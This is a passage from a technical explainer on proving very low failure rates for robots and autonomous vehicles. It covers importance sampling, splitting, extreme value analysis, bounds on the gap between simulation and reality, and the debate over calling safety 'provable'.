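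The method needs at least 29 runs to give a limit. With exactly 29, k is 29 and the limit is the highest force in any run. In general, the minimum number of runs is n = ln δ / ln τ, and setting τ = 1 − θ turns this into the rule for failure-free tests. The two rules agree because every run passes if the worst one stays below the danger level. He and colleagues include this worst-sample version among their tools. It needs the same number of runs for a given θ, but it also shows how much margin the robot had.

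Value at risk does not measure how much harm the worst runs cause, so two robots can have the same value at risk even if one's rare accidents cause bruises and the other's kill people. Testers can bound the average harm instead, but they must know the greatest possible harm beforehand, because no number of runs can rule out a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large loss. With the formula that Vincent and colleagues use, it takes at least 1.5 trillion runs to show with 95% confidence that average harm is below a millionth of the maximum. Formulas that account for how much the results vary can need far fewer runs when that variation is small.

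### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the testers see. About 100 failures give a typical error of 10%. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, plain sampling needs about 10⁸ runs to produce them, which would take 1,900 years at ten minutes a run.

Importance sampling produces the failures faster. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution Q, called the proposal, in which dangerous scenarios are more common than in the real distribution P. They then correct for the difference. The failure rate is

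r = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is the average of w(x)f(x) over scenarios drawn from Q, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of scenario x. To estimate this average, testers add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose a delivery robot fails only on ice. One scenario in 10,000 is icy, and the robot fails in 1% of those, so its true failure rate is 10⁻⁶. The testers make every run icy. Icy scenarios are now 10,000 times as common as in real use, so each has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs the robot fails about 100 times, and the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶. This estimate is as accurate as one from 100 million ordinary runs, but the testing takes ten weeks instead of 1,900 years.

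Testing only outside the verified region Ω is a special case of importance sampling in which every tested scenario has weight q, the probability that a real scenario lies outside Ω.

The weights are equal in these examples, but usually they vary, and the variation makes the estimate less accurate. For n runs,

(relative error)² = (average of w²f under Q / r² − 1) / n.

In the ice example, the average of w²f is 0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 9,900 runs. A few failures with very large weights can raise that average so much that the method no longer reduces the number of runs needed.

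### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Suppose low sun also makes the delivery robot fail, in five of every million scenarios, none of them icy. The true failure rate is now 6 × 10⁻⁶. Testers who make every run icy never see the new failures and still arrive at 10⁻⁶, which is six times too low. From the spread of their results, they would estimate an error of only 10%, and additional icy runs would make them more confident without correcting the failure rate.

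The correction is valid only if Q(x) is above zero wherever the robot can fail in real use, and a tiny Q(x) there still makes the estimate unreliable. If the proposal produces a sun failure once in a billion runs, each such failure has a weight of 5,000. Out of 100,000 series of 10,000 runs, about 99,999 would contain no sun failure and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, while the remaining one would give an estimate of about 50%. The average over all the series is correct, but almost every series would give a rate that is far too low.

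*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of rare harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can make the weights extremely large or cause the estimate to collapse, even when the proposal makes failures more frequent.

A defensive mixture limits the weights. Testers draw a share α of the scenarios from a targeted distribution S and the rest from the real distribution:

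Q(x) = αS(x) + (1 − α)P(x).

Since Q(x) is at least (1 − α)P(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the runs are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2.

The mixture prevents extreme weights, but it does little to find the missing failures. With α = 0.5, about 5,000 of 10,000 runs are ordinary, and together these have only a 2.5% chance of including a sun failure. When the targeted distribution misses most of the risk, as it does here, plain sampling needs fewer runs. It would take about 17 million to estimate the total rate to within 10%, compared with about 28 million for the mixture.

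### A certified bound from weighted tests

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine a search for failures with a guaranteed limit on the failure rate. They take a set of starting conditions that an engineer believes is safe, based on a simplified model, and test it in a more detailed simulator, which may be a black box.

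The program searches for failures using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried tests and how uncertain each prediction is. This surrogate model runs much faster than the simulator. The program usually picks its next test near the predicted boundary between success and failure, favouring points where the prediction is uncertain. Occasionally it picks a point at random, in case there are failures elsewhere. When the search ends, the program encloses the predicted failures in a shape with flat sides. The targeted distribution S covers this shape evenly, and a defensive mixture combines S with the ordinary distribution.

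The testers then run N new tests from the mixture. A failed test counts as its weight and a successful one as zero. Because the results are no longer just 0 or 1, the Clopper–Pearson limit does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues instead adapt an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the measured variation to limit how far an average can be from its true value. With confidence 1 − δ,

r ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

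Z is the average of the weighted results, V is their variance, and W = 1/(1 − α) is the largest possible weight. The square-root term allows for scatter in the results, and the last term for failures with large weights that the tests may have missed.

In the first trial, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. The engineers' simplified model assumed that it could slow down by 8 m/s², but in the simulator it managed only 3 m/s². Failures therefore occurred in a narrow strip along the edge of the supposedly safe set. The true failure rate, estimated from a hundred million plain runs, was 0.845%. When the number of tests grew tenfold, the gap between the certified limit and the true rate shrank almost tenfold. With plain sampling and a binomial limit, the same improvement required about a hundredfold increase in tests. This advantage cannot last indefinitely, because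 with a fixed α the variance never reaches zero and the square-root term eventually dominates.

The second trial used a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) whose state has 12 dimensions. It had to be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres throughout the five-second flight. The surrogate did not capture all the failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the tests from the targeted region. With a million tests and a δ of one in a million, importance sampling gave a certified limit of 1.38%, much closer to the true failure rate of about 1.37% than the 1.43% limit from plain sampling.

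Both failure rates are around 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than one in a million. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is about 8.6W/N. Even if no test fails and W is 1, its smallest possible value, showing a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes 8.6 million tests, nearly three times as many as the ordinary rule requires. With α = 0.5, it takes 17 million tests.

A better inequality could reduce these numbers, but not below the 3/θ of the ordinary rule. If an unknown fault lies entirely outside the targeted region, only the ordinary tests in the mixture can reveal it, and ruling it out takes about 3/θ of them. Importance sampling can therefore estimate a very low failure rate with few tests, but it can prove one with few tests only if the testers know where all the failures are. Formal methods could provide that knowledge by verifying everything outside the targeted region, and the testers could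 then drop the ordinary tests.

To use the method, testers must calculate P(x) and Q(x) for every scenario they draw. This is easy when a scenario is described by a few starting positions and speeds, but harder when it involves a road full of other drivers.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues found a practical way to calculate the weights for traffic. They first built a simulated highway from recordings of real drivers in Michigan. Every second, each surrounding car chooses one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) with the same probabilities as the recorded drivers.

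To make this traffic more dangerous, a program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. It adds up the products for each surrounding car and selects the car with the highest total. With probability ε that car behaves naturally, and otherwise it chooses among the dangerous manoeuvres. All other cars behave naturally, so their manoeuvres have the same probability in P and Q and cancel out of the weight. The program therefore only has to multiply the ratios for the altered moments. It altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

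In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous. Ordinary training failed because nearly all moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The researchers therefore deleted those moments from the training data and joined the rest together. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

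The table shows how many tests each study needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: highway, first driving model | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| 2021: highway, second driving model | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| 2023: two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023: three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
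| 2023: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |
| 2023: real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023: real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the 2023 method raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from about one in 6.3 million tests to one in 310. This reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of about 2,000. The reduction would have been 20,000-fold if the weights had been equal, but they varied.

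The researchers also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the rates in these tests for each type of crash. Another version of the network, which learned from tests it had generated itself, led to crash rates that were too low. A company testing a much safer car could not run enough tests in natural traffic to make this comparison and might not notice the error.

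In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars. The estimate, near one in a million from only 117 runs, relies almost entirely on the proposal. Without knowledge of how crashes happen, the researchers could use 117 runs without a failure only to rule out failure rates above 2.5%. They varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not other conditions such as the weather.

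Long drives also make it harder to certify a tight limit. In the 2021 method, when ε = 0.5, each altered moment can double the weight. After ten altered moments the largest possible weight is 1,024, and a limit that depends on it becomes very loose.

The same research group has since built these methods into a proposed test for outside assessors, who do not need to know how the car works inside. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of predefined situations, similar to a human driving test, with importance sampling in simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues justify the predefined situations by citing a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The finding also suggests that importance sampling concentrated on aggressive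 drivers may miss crashes in which nobody around the car does anything wrong.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Some methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 plain runs, the truck never crashed.

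The researchers then trained two search programs to choose errors that cause a crash. One, which used reinforcement learning, produced a crash in about 95% of its 300 final runs, but all the crashes followed a similar pattern. The other used a diffusion model, the kind of AI often used to generate images. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and the errors behind them were much more likely to occur. Four of the nine became impossible to avoid by braking, and the other five resulted from mistakes by the planning software.

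These crashes show engineers what to repair, but not how often the truck would crash in use, because the researchers did not weight the results and deliberately chose larger sensor errors than a truck meeting its specification should have. The 2,000 clean runs support only a limit of about 0.15% under those conditions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes, or that count many similar scenarios as if each were new.

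### Approaching failure in steps

Splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a failure means that a car hits a pedestrian. Before hitting the pedestrian, the car must come within five metres, then within three, and so on. If A₁ to A₆ are six such events, each closer to a collision than the last, and A₆ is the collision itself, then

P(collision) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₆ | A₅).

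If each factor is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁶. Testers can measure a probability of 0.1 with a modest number of runs.

Testers might begin with 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 in which the car came closest to the pedestrian. The largest distance among these becomes the first level. They then restart each of the 100 from the moment it reached that level, with new random events, until they again have 1,000 runs. The closest 100 of these set the next level, and the testers repeat the process until the car hits the pedestrian. In a related method, subset simulation, testers make small random changes to the selected scenarios and keep only the changed versions that still reach the level.

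According to *SCARCE* (2026), this reduces the number of runs from about 100/P to about N × |log₁₀ P|, where P is the failure probability and N is the number of runs per level. For P = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, that is 6,000 runs instead of 100 million, but the estimate is less accurate. With 1,000 independent runs per level, the typical error is about 23%, and reducing it to 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. In practice the error is larger because many runs share the same beginning, so they are not independent. For the same reason, testers cannot get a guaranteed limit on the overall failure probability by simply multiplying the Clopper–Pearson limits for each level.

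Splitting works only if testers can measure how close a run is to failure. Distance is a good measure when the car reacts a little too late, but a poor one when a child runs out from behind a parked van, because a moment earlier the car was no closer to an accident than in thousands of harmless runs. Testers who select runs by distance to visible pedestrians may discard the ones that lead to this accident. When nobody can write the measure down, as with safety violations by language models, *SCARCE* proposes learning it from data.

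A similar problem arises when a robot can fail in several ways, because the selected runs may all lead to the same kind of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with a proposal distribution whose parts can each concentrate on a different failure. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵.

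### Estimating collisions from near misses

Extreme value theory makes it possible to estimate the rate of an event that has never occurred in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. For vehicles, the method uses near misses to estimate the rate of crashes.

Let Y measure how dangerous a moment is, and let u be a threshold above which engineers call it a near miss. Under fairly general conditions, if u is high enough, the excess over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

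P(Y > u + y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Engineers fit the scale σ and shape ξ to recorded near misses, then extend the curve to the value of Y at which a collision occurs.

*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to field data from Volvo cars. It measured danger by the Brake Threat Number, the ratio of the braking needed to avoid a collision to the braking available. At a value of 1, the car needs all the braking it has. The paper used the near misses to estimate the average time between failures, with a confidence interval. It also developed a method for choosing the threshold using several criteria, because a threshold that is too low includes ordinary driving, which the formula does not describe, and one that is too high leaves too few events.

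The result depends strongly on ξ. Suppose a car exceeds a Brake Threat Number of 0.5 on one trip in 1,000, and the fitted scale is 0.1. The table shows the estimated chance of exceeding 1 on a trip.

| Shape ξ | Chance per trip |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 in a million |
| 0 | 7 in a million |
| −0.1 | 1 in a million |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1. The same data could therefore yield a risk estimate of one in a million or 17 in a million, and a valid confidence interval has to cover this whole range.

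Even a perfect fit is misleading if collisions have different causes from near misses. When a car sees a cyclist late, it may brake hard and stop just in time, and many such events help estimate how often it will stop too late. But a car that doesn't detect the cyclist at all never brakes, and it may complete hundreds of uneventful trips before hitting one. An emergency braking system also changes the pattern because it intervenes only beyond a certain level of danger, so near misses below that level provide no information about how often the system fails. He and colleagues warn that real data often violate the theory's assumptions, which include independent observations from an unchanging distribution, and that errors in the fitted parameters add to the problem.

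### A few dozen trials on a real robot

Researchers who train robot arms to fold laundry or load dishwashers often test on the real robot, where each trial takes minutes and somebody has to put the objects back. Vincent and colleagues note that their limits also apply to repeated trials on a physical robot, which removes the behaviour gap if the tested robot is the one in use. The table shows the Clopper–Pearson upper limits on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

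| Trials | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 20% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

A few dozen trials can show that a robot usually succeeds, which is useful when many learned policies still fail at a large share of their tasks. But that is too few trials to show that the robot is safe. A robot that injures someone in one of every 100 attempts has a 74% chance of completing 30 trials without an injury. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would require 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take three weeks of nonstop testing at one trial a minute.

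Testing several policies and reporting only the best one weakens the evidence further. If ten policies each fail 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at least one completes 30 trials without a failure. Its developers might then claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 9.5%. Vincent and colleagues showed with a simulated robot hand that such comparisons require a correction. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of policies, which raises the limit after 30 clean trials from 9.5% to 16%. Alternatively, the developers can choose the best policy from one set of trials and test only that policy in a new set.

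## How the difference between simulation and reality is bounded

A few dozen trials on a real robot cannot prove a very low failure risk, so most tests have to take place in simulation. Running more simulations does not shrink the behaviour gap or the environment gap, so these gaps can determine whether the proof succeeds.

### Why a close match is not enough

The total variation distance is one measure of how well a simulator matches reality. It is the largest difference, across all sets of scenarios, between a set's probability in simulation and its probability in reality. If it rains in 20% of simulated scenarios and 21% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.01.

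The scenarios that end in failure are also a set. Because f is 1 for every scenario in that set and 0 for all others, the two failure rates cannot differ by more than the distance:

|real risk − simulated risk| ≤ total variation distance.

A simulator with a distance of 1% would be very realistic. If half of a set of recordings were real and half simulated, even the best possible judge would identify only 50.5% of them correctly. But the inequality allows the simulated failure rate to differ from the real one by 0.01, which is 10,000 times a limit of one in a million.

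The error is that large only if the whole mismatch concerns failures. Much of it may concern harmless details, such as the colours of parked cars. But the distance combines every kind of mismatch into a single number, so engineers can't use it to tell harmless differences from dangerous ones.

### Bounding how much likelier failures are in reality

Engineers get a more useful bound by comparing probabilities one scenario at a time. Suppose that every scenario ending in failure is at most R times as likely in reality as in simulation. Adding up all the failures gives

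real risk = Σ P_real(x) f(x) ≤ Σ R × P_sim(x) f(x) = R × simulated risk.

This covers both gaps. If R is 3, the simulated risk must be below a third of θ. For θ = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 9 million simulated tests without a failure instead of 3 million, and the extra tests require only computer time.

The colours of parked cars no longer matter, because R concerns only failures. The simulator may also exaggerate dangers, since that makes R smaller. In importance sampling terms, the simulator is the proposal and R is the largest weight a failure can have. If the real robot can fail in a way that never occurs in simulation, no finite R exists. Engineers can let the ratio exceed R in some scenarios by adding the real probability of those scenarios to the bound, but that probability must then also be well below θ.

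R is hard to limit for long scenarios. The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply as well. If each step is at most 1.01 times as likely in reality as in simulation, then over 1,000 steps

R = 1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000.

A simulator that runs at ten steps a second reaches 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep R below 2 over those steps, engineers would have to show that each step's ratio is at most about 1.0007.

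In a typical scenario, the errors partly cancel. If the simulation makes each step 1% too likely or 1% too unlikely at random, the probability of a 1,000-step scenario is usually off by a factor of only about 1.4. But the bound has to hold for failures, where the errors may all be in the same direction. For example, if simulated drivers are slightly too quick to brake at every moment, a driver who fails to brake for several seconds will be far too rare in the simulation. Engineers can make R much smaller if they can show that simulation and reality differ at only a few steps. With 20 such steps, R is about 1.22.

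### Comparing matched runs

Testing the real robot would be the ideal way to measure the gap between its simulated and real behaviour, according to He and colleagues, but this is hard to do on a large scale. They suggest first tracing the gap to its sources, such as how the robot perceives, makes decisions, carries out motor commands and moves. Engineers can then correct the simulated robot and compare it with the real one again.

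Engineers compare simulation and reality directly by running matched trials. They put the same object in the same place in the laboratory and in the simulator, run the same AI model in both, and record the results. If the real robot never fails in a trial where the simulated one succeeds, then after n matched trials the probability of such a mismatch is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by less than about 3/n.

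For very low risks, this takes too many trials. Showing that the gap is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes 6 million matched trials without such a case. The engineers could prove a risk below one in a million without the simulator, using only 3 million failure-free trials on the real robot.

Engineers need far fewer trials when they know where the failures are. Suppose the delivery robot fails only on ice, which occurs in one scenario in 10,000. An overall gap of 5 × 10⁻⁷ then corresponds to a gap of 0.5% on ice. Engineers could rule out a gap that large with 600 matched runs on ice, which they could do on a test track. This argument doesn't hold if the robot can also fail elsewhere.

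### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Matched trials are more useful when failures are common. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of accurate measurements. With N simulated trials and n matched pairs, the estimate is

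average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 20 matched trials, it succeeds 15 times in simulation and 13 times in reality. The correction is −2/20, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate of its real success rate is 70%. If the matched pairs are a random sample of the situations in question, this estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes it less precise.

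Extra simulations can remove the uncertainty in the first average but not in the correction. The method therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. When real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5 for the method to help.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial scores for steps such as grasping the object. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. They tested it with other objects, using five starting positions for each. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. They would have needed about 80 real objects to get an equally narrow interval without simulation.

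Another test used π₀ after further training on seven objects. Leaving out the hardest of four starting positions eliminated both the correlation between real and simulated results and the savings. The robot succeeded more often from the remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict which attempts would still fail. This limitation matters for safety work, which is concerned with the failures that remain.

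*Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related technique, control variates, to estimate measures of real driving, such as how close a car comes to others at intersections. For that measure, 138 real samples and 781 simulated ones gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone would have.

| Robot and measure | Real samples | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
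| Arm with the tomato policy, average score | 60 objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm with π₀, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm with π₀, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car, closest distance at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |

The large saving for the car depends on a nearly perfect correlation, and the measure is a distance that every drive produces, not a crash rate. Badithela and colleagues also point out that the usual interval for control variates has no guarantee when samples are few. In their tests, adding simulations could make these intervals contain the true value less often. SureSim's intervals are guaranteed even with few samples, but only if the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. The additional simulated objects came from a separate digital library, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real collection,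 so the guarantee holds only as far as the two collections match.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, checked the same kind of correction against a larger number of real trials. A robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, π₀ and its successor π₀.₅, they ran 1,000 simulated trials, three separate sets of 20 matched trials, and 300 real trials as a reference.

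| Policy | Success rates from 20 real trials | Same sets combined with simulation | Rate in 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. The largest error fell from 10 to 6 points for π₀.₅ and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π₀. This is encouraging, but three estimates give little information about how much such estimates usually vary. By the standard calculation, a value of 2.6 from three results is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 1 to 16 points.

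These methods can save a laboratory a lot of work when it compares policies that succeed in 60% or 80% of attempts, but they don't make it easier to prove a failure rate of one in a million. If a robot fails that rarely, 60 matched trials will almost certainly contain no failures. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is simply the simulator's rate. The real robot could still fail in up to 4.9% of cases in which the simulated one succeeds, because 60 trials are too few to rule that out.

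### Bounding the difference in motion

Engineers can also compare how the real and simulated robots move, which they can measure even in runs without a failure. If they can set an upper limit on the difference at each step, a controller can treat the difference as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and keep the robot far enough from obstacles to allow for it.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator with random effects such as sensor noise. Their simulation-gap function, γ(x, u), is a limit on the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state, for every state x and command u. They construct it in four steps:

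1. They choose sample states so close together that every possible state is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample state and for each command, they run the model once and the simulator 1,000 times, and average the simulator's results.
3. They fit the lowest formula that covers all the differences they found, plus a margin for the limited number of runs.
4. They add a margin for the states between the samples, and another for the randomness there.

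The third step requires a limit M on the variance of the simulator's next state. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of N runs is then off by more than δ with a probability of at most M/(δ²N). The fourth step requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the motion can change from one state to a neighbouring one. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both limits from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates. The Lipschitz condition is also hard to meet when a robot touches something, because contact can change its speed almost instantly.

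The researchers tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator does the same thing every time, and its controller hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. With the new gap function, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the guarantee was 95.95%. In a second test, with a simulated pendulum, the guarantee was 93.8%.

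The guarantee applies to the average path, not to each individual run. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are evidence about individual runs, but they only support a collision rate below 0.3% from that one starting point.

The proof also has a gap. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of error for one state and one command, but the controller relies on γ being valid for all states and commands at once. Adding up the individual chances of error would cover them all, but with so many sample states the sum would be far above 1, which gives no useful limit.

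Some of the printed figures are also inconsistent. With the stated position margin of 0.01, the formulas give an overall guarantee of about 57%, while a margin of 0.05 would support the stated 95.95%. The gap function allows a position error of about 11 centimetres per step, but the robot can move only one centimetre in the stated step length of 0.01 seconds. No controller could correct errors of that size at every step, so the collision-free runs do not confirm the guarantee.

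A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily make the limit tighter. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for γ, for systems without random effects. For a wheeled robot that can also move sideways, the network's limit was up to 11 centimetres at the sampled states. The paper's formula adds a margin of about 20 centimetres for the states between samples. The total can therefore reach about 31 centimetres, while the robot moves at most 30 centimetres per step in each direction. Closer samples would reduce the margin, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

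Both papers compare a mathematical model with a simulator, and neither uses a physical robot. They therefore bound the difference between two models of a robot and assume that the simulator, the more detailed of the two, is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

The TurtleBot's 44 collisions are a small example of how a mismatch between simulation and reality can hide a risk. He and colleagues write that testing in simulation can severely underestimate the risk, and they refer to a demonstration in their supplement. None of the supplement's five sections contains this demonstration, so they don't measure how large the underestimate can be.

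### Learned models of the surroundings

The environment gap depends on whether events in the simulation occur as often as in reality. For traffic, engineers can learn the frequencies from recordings, as they did for the simulated Michigan highway. This works well for ordinary driving, but recordings contain few rare events. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs in one scenario in a million, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 recorded scenarios contain no example of it. A model trained on them may give the manoeuvre a probability of zero, which makes R infinite.

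He and colleagues propose using generative AI and world models to simulate the surroundings. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, for example in response to the robot's actions. Some world models produce their predictions as video. Badithela and colleagues see them as a quick alternative to ordinary simulators because they can set up a scene from text or a picture, but add that the models can hallucinate and that reproducing real motion accurately is still a major challenge. A forum post, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, argues that no simulator ever fully matches reality. It cites a 2026 evaluation in which AMI Labs, a company that develops world models, found current models brittle, and notes that even this result was validated only in simulation.

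He and colleagues suggest measuring the environment gap with density-ratio estimation, which estimates how much more likely a scenario is in reality than in simulation. A common method is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated scenarios. If the classifier gives a scenario a probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). A probability of 75% means the scenario is about three times as likely in reality. Engineers could use these estimates to find and correct the simulator's worst mismatches.

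Density-ratio estimation is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it estimates the ratio without setting an upper limit on it. The classifier can only use the features it receives, so one that compares only speeds and distances will miss a difference in how wet roads reflect headlights. It also needs real examples, and recorded failures are scarce. He and colleagues present both density-ratio estimation and world models as research directions and report no experiments with either.

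### People who react to the robot

People may behave differently around a robot, so He and colleagues divide the variables in its surroundings into two groups. Naturalistic variables, such as the weather, hardly depend on the robot, and engineers can model them from recordings. For adversarial variables, which depend strongly on the robot, engineers assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable given the law, other rules and expert knowledge of the setting.

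He and colleagues treat the behaviour of surrounding drivers as naturalistic, which is doubtful when people recognise a car as driverless. Once drivers learn that the car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often, and recordings made before its arrival would not show this. Pedestrians may also step into the road more readily if they expect the car to stop.

Assuming the worst case avoids having to predict how often people will do each thing, but someone has to decide which behavior counts as reasonable. If any behavior is allowed, a person can always jump in front of a car too late for it to stop, so the worst-case risk is 1. Strict restrictions lower the bound but exclude some of what people actually do.

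Engineers can combine the worst case with a limit on how often it arises. Suppose people try to provoke the robot in at most one scenario in 10,000, and the most effective permitted provocation makes it fail in at most 1% of those. Provocation then contributes up to 10⁻⁶ to the residual risk, enough to use up a limit of one in a million. Attempts may also quickly become more frequent if a successful trick becomes popular.

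### The dispute over "provable"

Some researchers object to the word "provable" because every proof about a real robot depends on assumptions like these. One exchange about this took place in 2024 under a forum post now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, where "modulo" means "apart from".

According to the post, engineers could prove a self-driving car safe in layers. They would start with a verified operating system kernel and use ordinary reliability engineering to limit how often sensors and mechanical parts fail. They would then add Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for things such as distance and right of way. A simple, verified program would block any neural network command that breaks these rules. If the assumptions hold, including that other road users behave lawfully, the car will not cause an accident unless its sensors are wrong,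 and the probability of a sensor error is bounded.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied that this approach works for known hazards, such as a brake failure, but is hard to extend to perception. A car would have to recognise when it sees something unlike its training data. It can do this only if its internal representation separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, which Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee. The car would also have to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. Dietterich concluded, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author agreed and changed the title.

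Another critic called the world of the RSS proof a toy world, because real roads can be slippery, a car can misread the layout of a junction, and pedestrians do not follow formal rules. The post's author replied that the claim was only that the car would not cause accidents, not that none would happen. The RSS paper does cover pedestrians. For example, it requires a car on a residential street to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from them. But the critic had found a mistake in the post, which said that such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. The author changed "have" to "cause".

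The correction matters for residual risk, which counts every failure regardless of fault. A proof that a car never causes an accident does not limit how often the car is involved in one. Fault can also be hard to define. One commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier.

Dietterich's argument rules out an unconditional proof of safety on a public road. Conditional proofs are still useful because their explicit assumptions show engineers what to check. Engineers can measure on a test track whether the brakes always achieve 2 m/s², and repeat the proof with a lower value if they don't. Defenders of the word "provable" are right about assumptions that can be tested in this way.

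Test-track experiments cannot check the assumption that no unknown hazard exists, because testers cannot reproduce a hazard that nobody has thought of. Only real-world experience can establish a limit on how often such hazards cause failures. By the rule of 3/θ, establishing a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million real scenarios without a failure. The framework of He and colleagues includes unknown hazards in principle, as part of the environment gap, but a proof still needs a number for that gap.

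## Lowering the limit in stages

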